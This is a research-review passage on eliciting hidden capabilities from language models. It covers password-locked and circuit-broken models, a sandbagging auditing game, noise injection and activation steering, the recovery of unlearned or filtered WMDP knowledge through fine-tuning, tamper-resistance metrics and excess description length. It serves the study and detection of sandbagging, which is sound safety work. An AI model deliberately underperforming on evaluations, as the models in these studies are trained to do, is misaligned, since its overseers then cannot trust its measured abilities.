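Training on demonstrations can always teach a model some of the ability it seems to uncover. Reinforcement learning reduces this worry because the model trains on its own attempts, and the only outside information it gets is which of them succeeded. In expert iteration, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on 64 of the best attempts, and repeated this fifty times. In another method, they had the model write two answers to each problem and trained it to prefer the better one.

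Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. They did much worse on mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, because it almost never produced a correct solution for the training to reward. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked models to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, because there were no successes to reward, even though the ability was just as present in these models. Fine-tuning first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, because the model then succeeded often enough to learn from.

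The way the models were locked in these experiments probably makes reinforcement learning look better at recovering hidden abilities than it is. Because the weak model had learned to imitate the strong one, even its bad answers were attempts at the right kind of solution. A model that hides an ability for some other reason may not come as close in its attempts.

### Locks designed to resist fine-tuning

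*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) compared several ways of eliciting hidden abilities. It tested password-locked models and a harder kind that combined the lock with circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to be different when the password is absent. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in the earlier study, prompting could recover hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, failed on multiple choice.

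Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report independent measurements on the same kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They used Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had made, some from a base model and some from a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

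| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the opening of the model's reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompting did far better than fine-tuning. The instruction-following model scored 17.8% after full fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. It may still have been avoiding the right answers, or it may have produced replies that didn't count as answers. The results of full fine-tuning on the base model also varied, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs, so one low score would be weak evidence about what the weights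 contain.

These numbers look inconsistent with those of Le and colleagues, who locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. They measured recovery as a share of the gap that the lock had created:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy after elicitation} - \text{accuracy while locked}}{\text{accuracy with the password} - \text{accuracy while locked}}$$

By this measure, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% on every model. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues say they fine-tuned on a small number of correct demonstrations, but Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds when the demonstrations were multiple-choice.

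Circuit-breaking made more of a difference in Le and colleagues' experiments. When they added it to a locked model of their own, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. With the password, the same model scored within four percentage points of its original level, so the ability was intact and fine-tuning had failed to recover it. Yet on the circuit-broken base model in the table, fine-tuning reached 58.4%, about the same as the best prompting. Whether circuit-breaking withstands fine-tuning seems to depend on the model and its training.

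### Models that improved although they hid nothing

All these experiments begin with a model that hides an ability. An evaluator who sees a score rise after fine-tuning doesn't know whether the model was hiding one, and also needs to know how often scores rise in models that hide nothing. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested this in a contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below their ability on a test.

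Two of the five models, code-named Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless a password was present. The other three had no deliberately hidden ability. In the second phase of the contest, the investigators could fine-tune the models. For a given model and test, they took one transcript in which a version of Claude solved a problem that was difficult for the model, trained the model on it many times, and kept the checkpoint with the largest improvement.

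A single demonstration restored everything that Cedar and Oak had hidden. But some of the honest models improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and the investigators continued to believe that it was sandbagging. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their trusted model for comparison, gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test.

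The trusted model gained the same 10 points on the reasoning questions when the investigators trained it on a transcript about programming instead. One programming solution can hardly have taught it the content of those questions. The training more likely led the model to work through problems more carefully or to present its answers in the expected form. If so, the improvement revealed an ability that the weights already supported, although nobody had hidden it.

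In tic-tac-toe, training clearly taught the models how to pass the test. Most of them scored close to 100% after training on one game. Their opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves from that game, even if it didn't understand tic-tac-toe.

Taylor and colleagues found that the size of an improvement can also be misleading. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score on a set of hacking puzzles by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points or so came from something other than removing the lock, perhaps from the demonstration correcting ordinary mistakes in using the tools. Choosing the best-scoring stage of training also inflates the figure a little, because scores fluctuate and the highest of several is partly luck.

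These false positives matter because the experiments with locked models measure how often fine-tuning raises a score *given* a hidden ability, whereas an evaluator wants to know how likely a hidden ability is *given* that the score rose. Suppose that a demonstration raises the scores of 95% of the models that hide something and 30% of those that don't, and that half of all models hide something. Among the models whose scores rise, the share that had been hiding an ability is

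$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5} = 0.76$$

These invented numbers show that even a nearly perfect method of uncovering hidden abilities leaves considerable doubt about whether a model was hiding any, if the method also improves ordinary models. Ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate the real numbers. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for getting a model's full performance, but consider it much less reliable for finding out whether the model had been holding back.

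Investigators in the contest also tried a version of harmful fine-tuning, training models to give helpful answers to harmful requests, as researchers had done in 2023. Refusals quickly fell to almost zero, but none of the models improved on the tests, and most scores went down. Cedar became willing to answer anything but still answered like a weaker model. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier experimenters had unlocked models this way, but often with training data much closer to the tests. Training a model to comply may therefore fail to reveal a hidden skill if the examples don't demonstrate that skill.

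Oak also shows a limit to unlocking across subjects. Its makers had trained it to underperform only on hacking puzzles. A demonstration from the reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but had no effect on its puzzle score. Cedar, which underperformed on almost everything, improved on many tests after training on one. Perhaps unlocking spread widely in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments because their locks covered all the subjects they tested.

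### Elicitation that cannot teach

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* and *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) both describe adding random numbers to a model's weights to see whether it performs better. Unlike fine-tuning data, which might teach the model something, the noise contains no information about any task, so a real improvement would mean that the model already had the ability. The 2024 paper included a model with a password lock on dangerous knowledge, made with the WMDP questions.

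Noise works poorly on password locks. It recovered at most 3% of the gap in Le and colleagues' eleven models. Taylor and colleagues took the best score over several levels of noise and found an average improvement of 9.4% on tasks where a model was underperforming, compared with 3.8% on tasks where it was not. The difference is too small and too variable to identify a sandbagging model.

Le and colleagues had much more success with a targeted change to the model's internal activity. They found a pattern whose strength differed between the locked and unlocked states, and set it to its unlocked strength. They used the same value for every question, so the change could not have supplied the answer to any particular one. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in their eleven models. On the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99% and 94% for the two Mistral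 versions and 44% for a Gemma model. Steering seems to have failed in the earlier work at least partly because adding a fixed amount to the pattern didn't bring it to the right strength.

In models password-locked on both school science and dangerous biology, a pattern measured on school science questions also unlocked answers about dangerous biology. School science does not contain those answers, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. This is one of the clearest demonstrations of uncovering so far, but the method requires examples of the model behaving honestly, which Le and colleagues obtained with the password. When they estimated the pattern without the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

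### Are artificial locks too shallow?

The same result supports an obvious objection to the whole design. In one of Le and colleagues' models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the pattern had a strength of −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low as they raised it, then jumped at about 61% of the way, which is a strength of roughly

$$-28 + 0.61 \times (68 + 28) \approx 31$$

A brief training run added the lock on top of a complete ability, so it isn't surprising that another brief training run can turn it off. An ability that pretraining left unreachable may have no such lock to turn off.

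Greenblatt and colleagues saw another sign that the locks are shallow. Fine-tuning locked models on a few of the *weak* model's answers slightly raised their accuracy on two of the four tasks, although it should have made no difference. Almost any disturbance seems to loosen such a lock a little, but this effect can explain only a fraction of the accuracy that good demonstrations recovered.

To meet the objection, the researchers compared locks added by fine-tuning with locks present from the start of training. They used small networks of 18 million parameters and an artificial task of applying a sequence of simple functions to four digits. There were 32 functions, and the weak answers left out 16 of them. Some networks learned the whole task before acquiring the lock. Others learned from the password-dependent data from the beginning, so they never went through a stage at which they did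 the task well without the password.

The networks locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level, but a small number was still enough to unlock them. Longer locking also made the other networks harder to unlock. This is decent evidence that fine-tuning can undo locking even when it wasn't added recently, although nobody knows whether the factor of two to four would hold for a large language model.

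It answers only part of the objection. Even the networks locked from the start had practised the correct answers throughout training, with a password that reliably produced them. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this practice may make a hidden ability unusually "salient", and so easier to recover by fine-tuning than an ability the model learned incidentally. They conclude that their results are less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate hiding. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that decided for itself to underperform might resist in ways that a password-locked model doesn't.

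How an ability is hidden affects whether it can be recovered. Le and colleagues compared models that underperformed because of an instruction in the prompt with models that had a trained lock. The patterns in the two kinds of model were almost unrelated, and setting the prompted models' pattern in the locked ones recovered nothing. They also used reinforcement learning to train models to answer badly whenever the prompt looked like a test. Their method reversed this in three families of models, so it isn't limited to models locked with passwords. But when the model underperformed over a whole written answer instead of at a single letter, three of four runs could not restore its performance without spoiling its fluency.

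These experiments also include no ability that only fine-tuning can bring out, since a prompt containing the password can reach every locked ability. If abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out are less practised than the locked ones, they will probably take more data to bring out. Because larger datasets can also teach the model more, a successful fine-tune is likely to be hardest to interpret for the abilities that are hardest to reach.

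## Experiments on models whose dangerous knowledge was removed or never given

If fine-tuning draws on what pretraining stored, it should produce dangerous knowledge faster in a model that still holds it than in one that never had it. Researchers have tested this using unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, and pretraining data filtering, which removes texts on a subject before training starts.

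Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that there is no reliable baseline for judging whether the number of training steps a model needs to regain unlearned knowledge is small. They avoided the problem by retraining models on data that didn't contain the answers to the test. Later experiments on filtering came close to supplying the baseline, because they measured how long a model takes to learn a subject that was filtered out of its original training data.

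### WMDP and the unlearning method published with it

Most of these experiments measure dangerous knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice questions that Dombrowski and colleagues also used. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as its precursors and components. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on those as on the published questions, so the published ones seem to be a reasonable proxy for the more sensitive ones.

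Li and colleagues also published an unlearning method, which works on the model's internal activity. Let $M_0(x)$ be the original model's activity at one layer when it reads a text $x$, and $M(x)$ the activity of the model in training. The training minimises

$$\lVert M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,h)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

where $x_f$ is a text on the dangerous subject and $x_r$ is ordinary text from Wikipedia. To find the direction $h$, they subtracted the model's activity when a prompt called it an expert on the subject from its activity when a prompt called it a novice. The first term therefore pushes the model towards a novice's activity on dangerous texts, and the second keeps its activity on other texts as it was. The numbers $c$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the push and the weight of the second term.

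On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, the method lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Random guessing would score 25%. The model's overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

Li and colleagues took further results as signs that the knowledge was really gone. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity picked out the right answers barely more often than chance. They also tried an automated search, on only two questions, for a prompt that would draw out the knowledge. It had not succeeded after 2,500 steps, while fewer than 50 were enough on the original model.

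Fine-tuning, however, restored the cybersecurity score. The paper is inconsistent about which texts were used for this training. According to its main description, they were the general computing texts, which would make the result good evidence that the model still stored the knowledge. But the graph's caption lists the texts on offensive security, which could have taught the model the answers again.

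Researchers still judge unlearning largely by benchmark scores. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. *K-Bench* (2026) observes that methods which change the weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge remains.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict idea of removal. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning has really removed the date from a model, then the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different in that imaginary case. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning process, removal means that

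$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one could learn about the answer by examining the weights. Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so they test for it indirectly.

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, in the sense that knowing the others doesn't help anyone guess the one left out. They divide the facts into five equal parts.
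2. They apply unlearning to all five parts.
3. They retrain the model on four parts, 628 facts in all, and test it on the 157 facts in the fifth.

One of their datasets consists of events and their years, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980 and Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975. Suppose that the retraining data contains the fact about Pac-Man and the test asks about the king, with 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as the options. Nothing about Pac-Man favours 1975. A model with no stored knowledge would get about a quarter of the 157 questions right, which is 39, with a standard deviation of

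$$\sqrt{157 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 5.4$$

If the retrained model got 110 right, it would be 13 standard deviations above that. The retraining data cannot have taught it the answers, which rules out reading (c). Refusal is an unlikely explanation too, because nobody had trained the model to decline questions about dates. That leaves reading (b), in which the weights still held the answers and unlearning had made them hard to reach. (A model could also work out the king's date from the year of General Franco's death, if it remembered that. But it would then have got Franco's date from its weights.)

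Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three datasets of facts from pretraining: the years, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, which is a version of Li and colleagues' method; gradient difference, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable while still learning from other text; and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

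They report the result as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the rate was above 88% with every method. The rate is measured against the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the accuracy before unlearning. Retraining both models makes the comparison better, because any gain from practising the question format appears in both accuracies and largely cancels.

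The ratio does flatter recovery a little, since even an ignorant model scores about 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would put the unlearned model at 61.6%. Measured from the level of guessing, it would have recovered

$$\frac{61.6 - 25}{70 - 25} \approx 81\%$$

of the knowledge, which is still most of it.

Making the unlearning stronger did not remove the facts either. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, yet retraining still restored much of the lost accuracy on the years.

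### Facts that fine-tuning had added

The argument depends on the facts being independent, which is hard to check for real history because every capable model has read about it. So Deeb and Roger also invented people with random names and random years of birth, which Llama 3 had never seen. When they retrained the model on four parts of this data and tested it on the fifth, its best accuracy was 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The small difference may be partly luck, because they kept the best result from a range of training settings.

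They then taught the model all the birthdays by fine-tuning, applied unlearning, and ran the test. Retraining recovered most of the accuracy after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, its accuracy after retraining in those two cases would be no more than about 35%, hardly better than that of a model that had never seen the birthdays.

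So the test does not always produce a recovery, which makes the high rates for pretrained facts more convincing. The low rates also suggest that facts learned in brief fine-tuning are easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, but they tried just one dataset of this kind, and the result was sensitive to a small error in the data. In an earlier version of the paper, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. The finding reversed when they fixed the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicates.

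Information may remain in the weights even when the recovery rate is low, because unlearning might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some facts wouldn't uncover the rest. To see how well the test works against finely targeted hiding, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays in the first half of its layers and then trained only the second half to hide some of them, so the hidden birthdays were certainly still in the weights. Accuracy on these dropped to 35%, compared with 82% on the other birthdays, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

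### Ten examples from outside the subject

The retraining data in these experiments still came from the same set of facts as the test questions. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned protected versions of Zephyr-7B on only ten texts from the material that unlearning was supposed to preserve, which by definition excludes the dangerous knowledge. The unprotected model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

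| Protection | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after ten examples | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (safety training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

NPO trains a model away from the correct answers. Łucki and colleagues used DPO, a common form of safety training, to make the model refuse questions on the same subjects. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, accuracy recovered completely under all three protections. Ten general texts cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand specialised questions, so nearly all the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights.

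The table also shows that unlearning differed little from safety training. Łucki and colleagues read off the model's most probable letter, as Dombrowski and colleagues did, so a written refusal didn't lower the score. Safety training still cut the score almost to chance. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, even when the test gives the model no way to refuse.

Removing particular patterns from the RMU model's internal activity as it ran also raised its score to 64.7%, without any training. Placing a specially optimised text before each question raised it to 53.9%. So a prompt could bring out at least some of this model's knowledge, though ordinary questions did not.

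### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for the others, removed texts related to dual-use biology, meaning biology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

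Their filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which another model had extracted from 24,453 documents on such subjects. The strong version removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% of those in a short final stage on selected data. A weaker version used a second classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the final stage, so it removed only 4.96% there. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that the total amount of training text stayed the same.

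Filtering did not visibly harm general abilities. On biology questions where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored at chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents, which include the papers experts used to write the WMDP biology questions. Each run went through the documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Safeguards added after pretraining usually last several hundred steps, so this is more than a tenfold improvement.

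The filtered models learned slowly even though the training data in this attack contained many of the answers, whereas ten texts without the answers had been enough for a model that had only undergone unlearning. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't give an exact ratio. O'Brien and colleagues made a direct comparison by applying circuit-breaking to their unfiltered model, to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology, and then fine-tuning both it and the filtered models on Wikipedia. The circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change.

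This is close to a controlled experiment, and only the model whose pretraining data covered the subject recovered. Stored knowledge makes recovery easy, but fine-tuning that adds no knowledge doesn't help a model that lacks it.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, so their models probably lacked some harmless background knowledge as well as the dangerous facts. Both gaps may have slowed the models' learning. A model trained with a narrower filter might learn the dangerous facts faster.

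The resistance is also modest in absolute terms. The attack used about one token of data for every 1,800 in pretraining, and a run took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands, and that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. They expect finding good data to be harder, and note that WMDP's questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. Their models are also weak by current standards, because they stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Several large developers have said that they filter pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had explained in detail what it removed or how well this worked.

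### When related data can replace the missing data

Filtering seems to work less well when the missing material resembles material that is easy to get. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left a group of viruses out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a version of the model on withheld sequences, with one species left out. After a short run, the model predicted that species' sequences about as well as ordinary sequences from its pretraining. The paper concludes that filtering was not tamper-resistant in this setting.

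This resembles the recovery that Deeb and Roger found, but it supports a different explanation. They chose facts that couldn't be inferred from one another, whereas related viruses share much of their genetic sequence, so training on some teaches a model a good deal about the rest. Fast recovery therefore doesn't prove that the weights already held the knowledge, because the subject may be regular enough to learn from a few relatives. Predicting a sequence is also much easier than designing one that would work.

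Recovery figures for biological models also depend on which sequences the test contains. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares each filtered model during fine-tuning with an unfiltered model of the same size, and expresses the point of recovery as an amount of compute. One of its checks leaves a virus family out of both the fine-tuning data and the test set of human-infecting virus sequences. That family made up 926 of the 1,461 test sequences (63%). Without such a check, a model could appear to have recovered broad knowledge of human-infecting viruses when it had mostly learned about one family.

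### Knowledge questions and practical skill

The language-model experiments share the main limitation of WMDP, which tests factual knowledge and not the skill of carrying out a task. Li and colleagues argue that a low score is still informative because it means a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon.

Deeb and Roger's design is also hard to extend to skills, because one cannot divide an ability such as programming into five parts that don't help with each other. Their version of WMDP omits apparent duplicates and questions that test skill, such as those asking what a piece of code would do, and keeps 785 of the 3,260 questions. Their strongest evidence for stored knowledge therefore concerns separate facts. It may well apply to skills, but showing that would require a different method.

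Multiple-choice scores can also be misleading, because a model can learn tricks for choosing an answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran the separate test in which the model doesn't see the options together.

Even so, a score can rise after fine-tuning when the model has learned or recovered little of the knowledge being tested. In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with false information, hoping to plant wrong beliefs in the filtered models. Training on these documents often raised the models' scores instead. The false documents can hardly have taught them the right answers, and the subject had been filtered out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues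 suspect that the training made the models better at exploiting the form of the questions.

Filtered models can also use dangerous knowledge that they don't hold. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they placed the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. The abstract served the same purpose as the French–English dictionary. Circuit-breaking prevented it, at least until they fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract as well, a combination that no safeguard withstood. (They add that where a model could look the information up, a person could usually look it up too.)

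A dangerous task may rely mostly on ordinary skills, with only a few steps that need specialised knowledge. Removing specialised texts from pretraining would leave the ordinary skills in place. Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case, since Li and colleagues note that most of its knowledge is as useful to defenders as to attackers.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn precise scientific facts, but can produce toxic text without any precise knowledge. If that is right, filtering can slow fine-tuning for dangerous knowledge without making refusals any harder to remove.

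### Putting a number on tamper resistance

Several of these studies report resistance as the number of training steps a safeguard survives. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) argue for measuring a model throughout an attack, not only before and after. A model that collapses after 400 steps has resisted longer than one that collapses after 50, even if both end in the same state.

At each step $t$ they multiply two numbers. Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They then take the area under the curve, which they call the tamper resistance integral:

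$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{safety}(t) \times \text{capability}(t)\, dt$$

They tested eleven models of up to 8 billion parameters over 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning and took measurements every 100 steps. The published values run from 0.145 to 0.358, so they are evidently averages over the run, not raw areas. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, ranked first. A version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs the model's internal activity during training, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for Llama 3.1 8B without any such defence.

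That last difference is too small to be meaningful. Each test used 100 fixed questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

There is also a problem with using the integral as a measure of resistance, because it depends heavily on what a model knew at the start. Take a small model with 30% accuracy on WMDP and 50% on the general tests, and a larger one with 70% and 75%. Suppose that the attack changes nothing in either. They score

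$$0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.35 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.30 \times 0.75 \approx 0.23$$

The small model ranks far higher because it knew less dangerous biology, although neither model changed. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini may owe its rank to its carefully selected synthetic training data, which would make it similar to a filtered model. This is plausible, but the score alone isn't enough to test it. Comparing each model with an unfiltered model of the same size and design, as O'Brien and colleagues did, gives a much clearer answer.

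The integral is better for detecting defences that work by breaking the model. A version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called TAR averaged 0.917 for safety over the attack, which means it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, while guessing would have got 25% right. Its capability averaged 0.144, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers on any subject. A low biology score from such a model is not evidence that its weights have lost the dangerous knowledge.

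## Measuring how much fine-tuning adds

The argument that a few examples could not have taught a model an ability depends on how much information the examples contain, and their number is a poor measure of that. Fifty answers to four-option questions carry at most 100 bits, two per answer. Fifty written answers of 300 tokens each carry about 15,000 bits at a moderate average loss of one bit per token. The number of examples also doesn't show how many the model needed. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models often recovered most of an ability from a single demonstration, while models pretrained without dual-use biology data were still behind after thousands of training steps.

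Donoway and colleagues replace the count with excess description length (EDL), which measures, in bits, how much generalizable information a model takes from its fine-tuning data.

### Excess description length

A model's loss on an answer is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that answer. With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is also the number of bits needed to encode the answer with the best code based on the model's predictions. An answer with a probability of 25% takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 87% takes 0.2 bits.

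To calculate EDL, one records the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, adds these losses up, and subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\,x_i,\,y_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights after the first $i-1$ examples, and $\ell$ is the loss. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on held-out examples from the same source. The sum covers only the first pass through the data, because after that the examples are no longer new. Later passes affect EDL only by changing the final test loss.

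Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a story. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too, but sending all the weights could take billions of bits. Both have the same starting model and have agreed on every detail of the training procedure. Bob has the training questions but not the answers. Alice encodes the first answer as briefly as the current model's predictions allow, and Bob decodes it with his identical copy. Both then train their models on that answer and move on to the next. As the models improve, they predict the answers better, so the messages get shorter. After training on the last answer, Bob has an exact copy of Alice's fine-tuned model.

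The sum in the formula is the total length of Alice's messages. Some of that length would be needed even with the finished model, which still can't predict every answer. Subtracting it gives the part that went into the weights and helps with new questions. An older measure by Whitney and colleagues subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach, which is usually unknown, while EDL requires only the training log and a test set.

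Consider an invented example with two models that answer four-option questions. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits per question, and both finish with a loss of 0.2 bits. One of them already has the ability, and its losses run 2.0, 0.3, and then 0.2 for every later example. Only the first two losses exceed the final one, so

$$\text{EDL} = (2.0-0.2)+(0.3-0.2) = 1.9 \text{ bits}$$

The other model has to learn the subject. Its loss falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.2 over 1,000 examples, which puts it 0.9 bits above the final loss on average:

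$$\text{EDL} \approx 1{,}000 \times 0.9 = 900 \text{ bits}$$

The models reach the same final score and may have trained on the same 1,000 examples, so neither the score nor the dataset size distinguishes them. The table shows what each model's EDL would be if it had trained on a different number of examples.

| Examples | Elicited: total bits | Elicited: bits per example | Taught: total bits | Taught: bits per example |
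|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.019 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.0019 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 0.00095 | 900 | 0.45 |

Donoway and colleagues propose using changes in per-example EDL to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it. If the model already had the ability, per-example EDL falls from the start. If training has to teach the ability, per-example EDL rises while the model is learning and falls only once further examples add nothing.

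They explain the rise with a simple model of a task that consists of $K$ separate concepts, each learnable from one example. Early on, most test questions involve a concept that hasn't appeared in training, so what the model has learned rarely helps. Later, each new concept adds to a model that can already answer most questions. Per-example EDL peaks after about $1.79K$ examples. With 100 concepts, the peak comes after about 179 examples, which cover about 83 of the concepts.

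A small EDL is a sign of elicitation only when it comes with a large improvement. In the table, the taught model's EDL is only 9 bits after 100 examples, but its loss is still 1.82, barely better than guessing.

### How the number can mislead

Suppose someone shuffles the answers in the training data so that they no longer match the questions. The model can memorise every answer, but this doesn't help it with new questions. Each training answer takes about 2 bits to encode when it first appears, and the answer to a new question still takes about 2 bits to encode with the finished model, so the EDL is close to zero however long training lasts. Donoway and colleagues recommend this as a check on the measurement, because if EDL stays well above zero with random answers, something is wrong.

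By the same reasoning, EDL can miss what a model learns when it memorises separate facts. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented people, learning four-fifths of the birthdays barely helped the model with the rest. A model could therefore memorise thousands of such birthdays and still have an EDL near zero on the others. Fine-tuning could likewise teach a model separate dangerous facts without raising its EDL, unless the test covered those facts.

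The answer format can cause a different error. A model may not know at first that it should reply with a single letter, and a few examples teach it that. Its loss then drops sharply, and per-example EDL may start high and fall. This pattern looks like elicitation even if the model has not yet learned the subject. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format beforehand.

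Refusals would probably have a similar effect on dangerous tasks. A model that is about to refuse gives any compliant answer a low probability, whatever it knows, so its losses at the start of fine-tuning partly reflect unwillingness. EDL would be low both for a model that had been refusing and for a willing model whose ability prompting had failed to elicit. A low EDL can help rule out that fine-tuning taught the ability, but one still needs a helpful-only model to distinguish these two cases.

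Training on one short answer can change a model's behavior substantially. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be answered correctly with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can produce all three kinds of answer needs only one example to identify which kind the task requires. If it assigned the three kinds equal probability, the example supplies $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, and the model can then answer every other sum in the right way.

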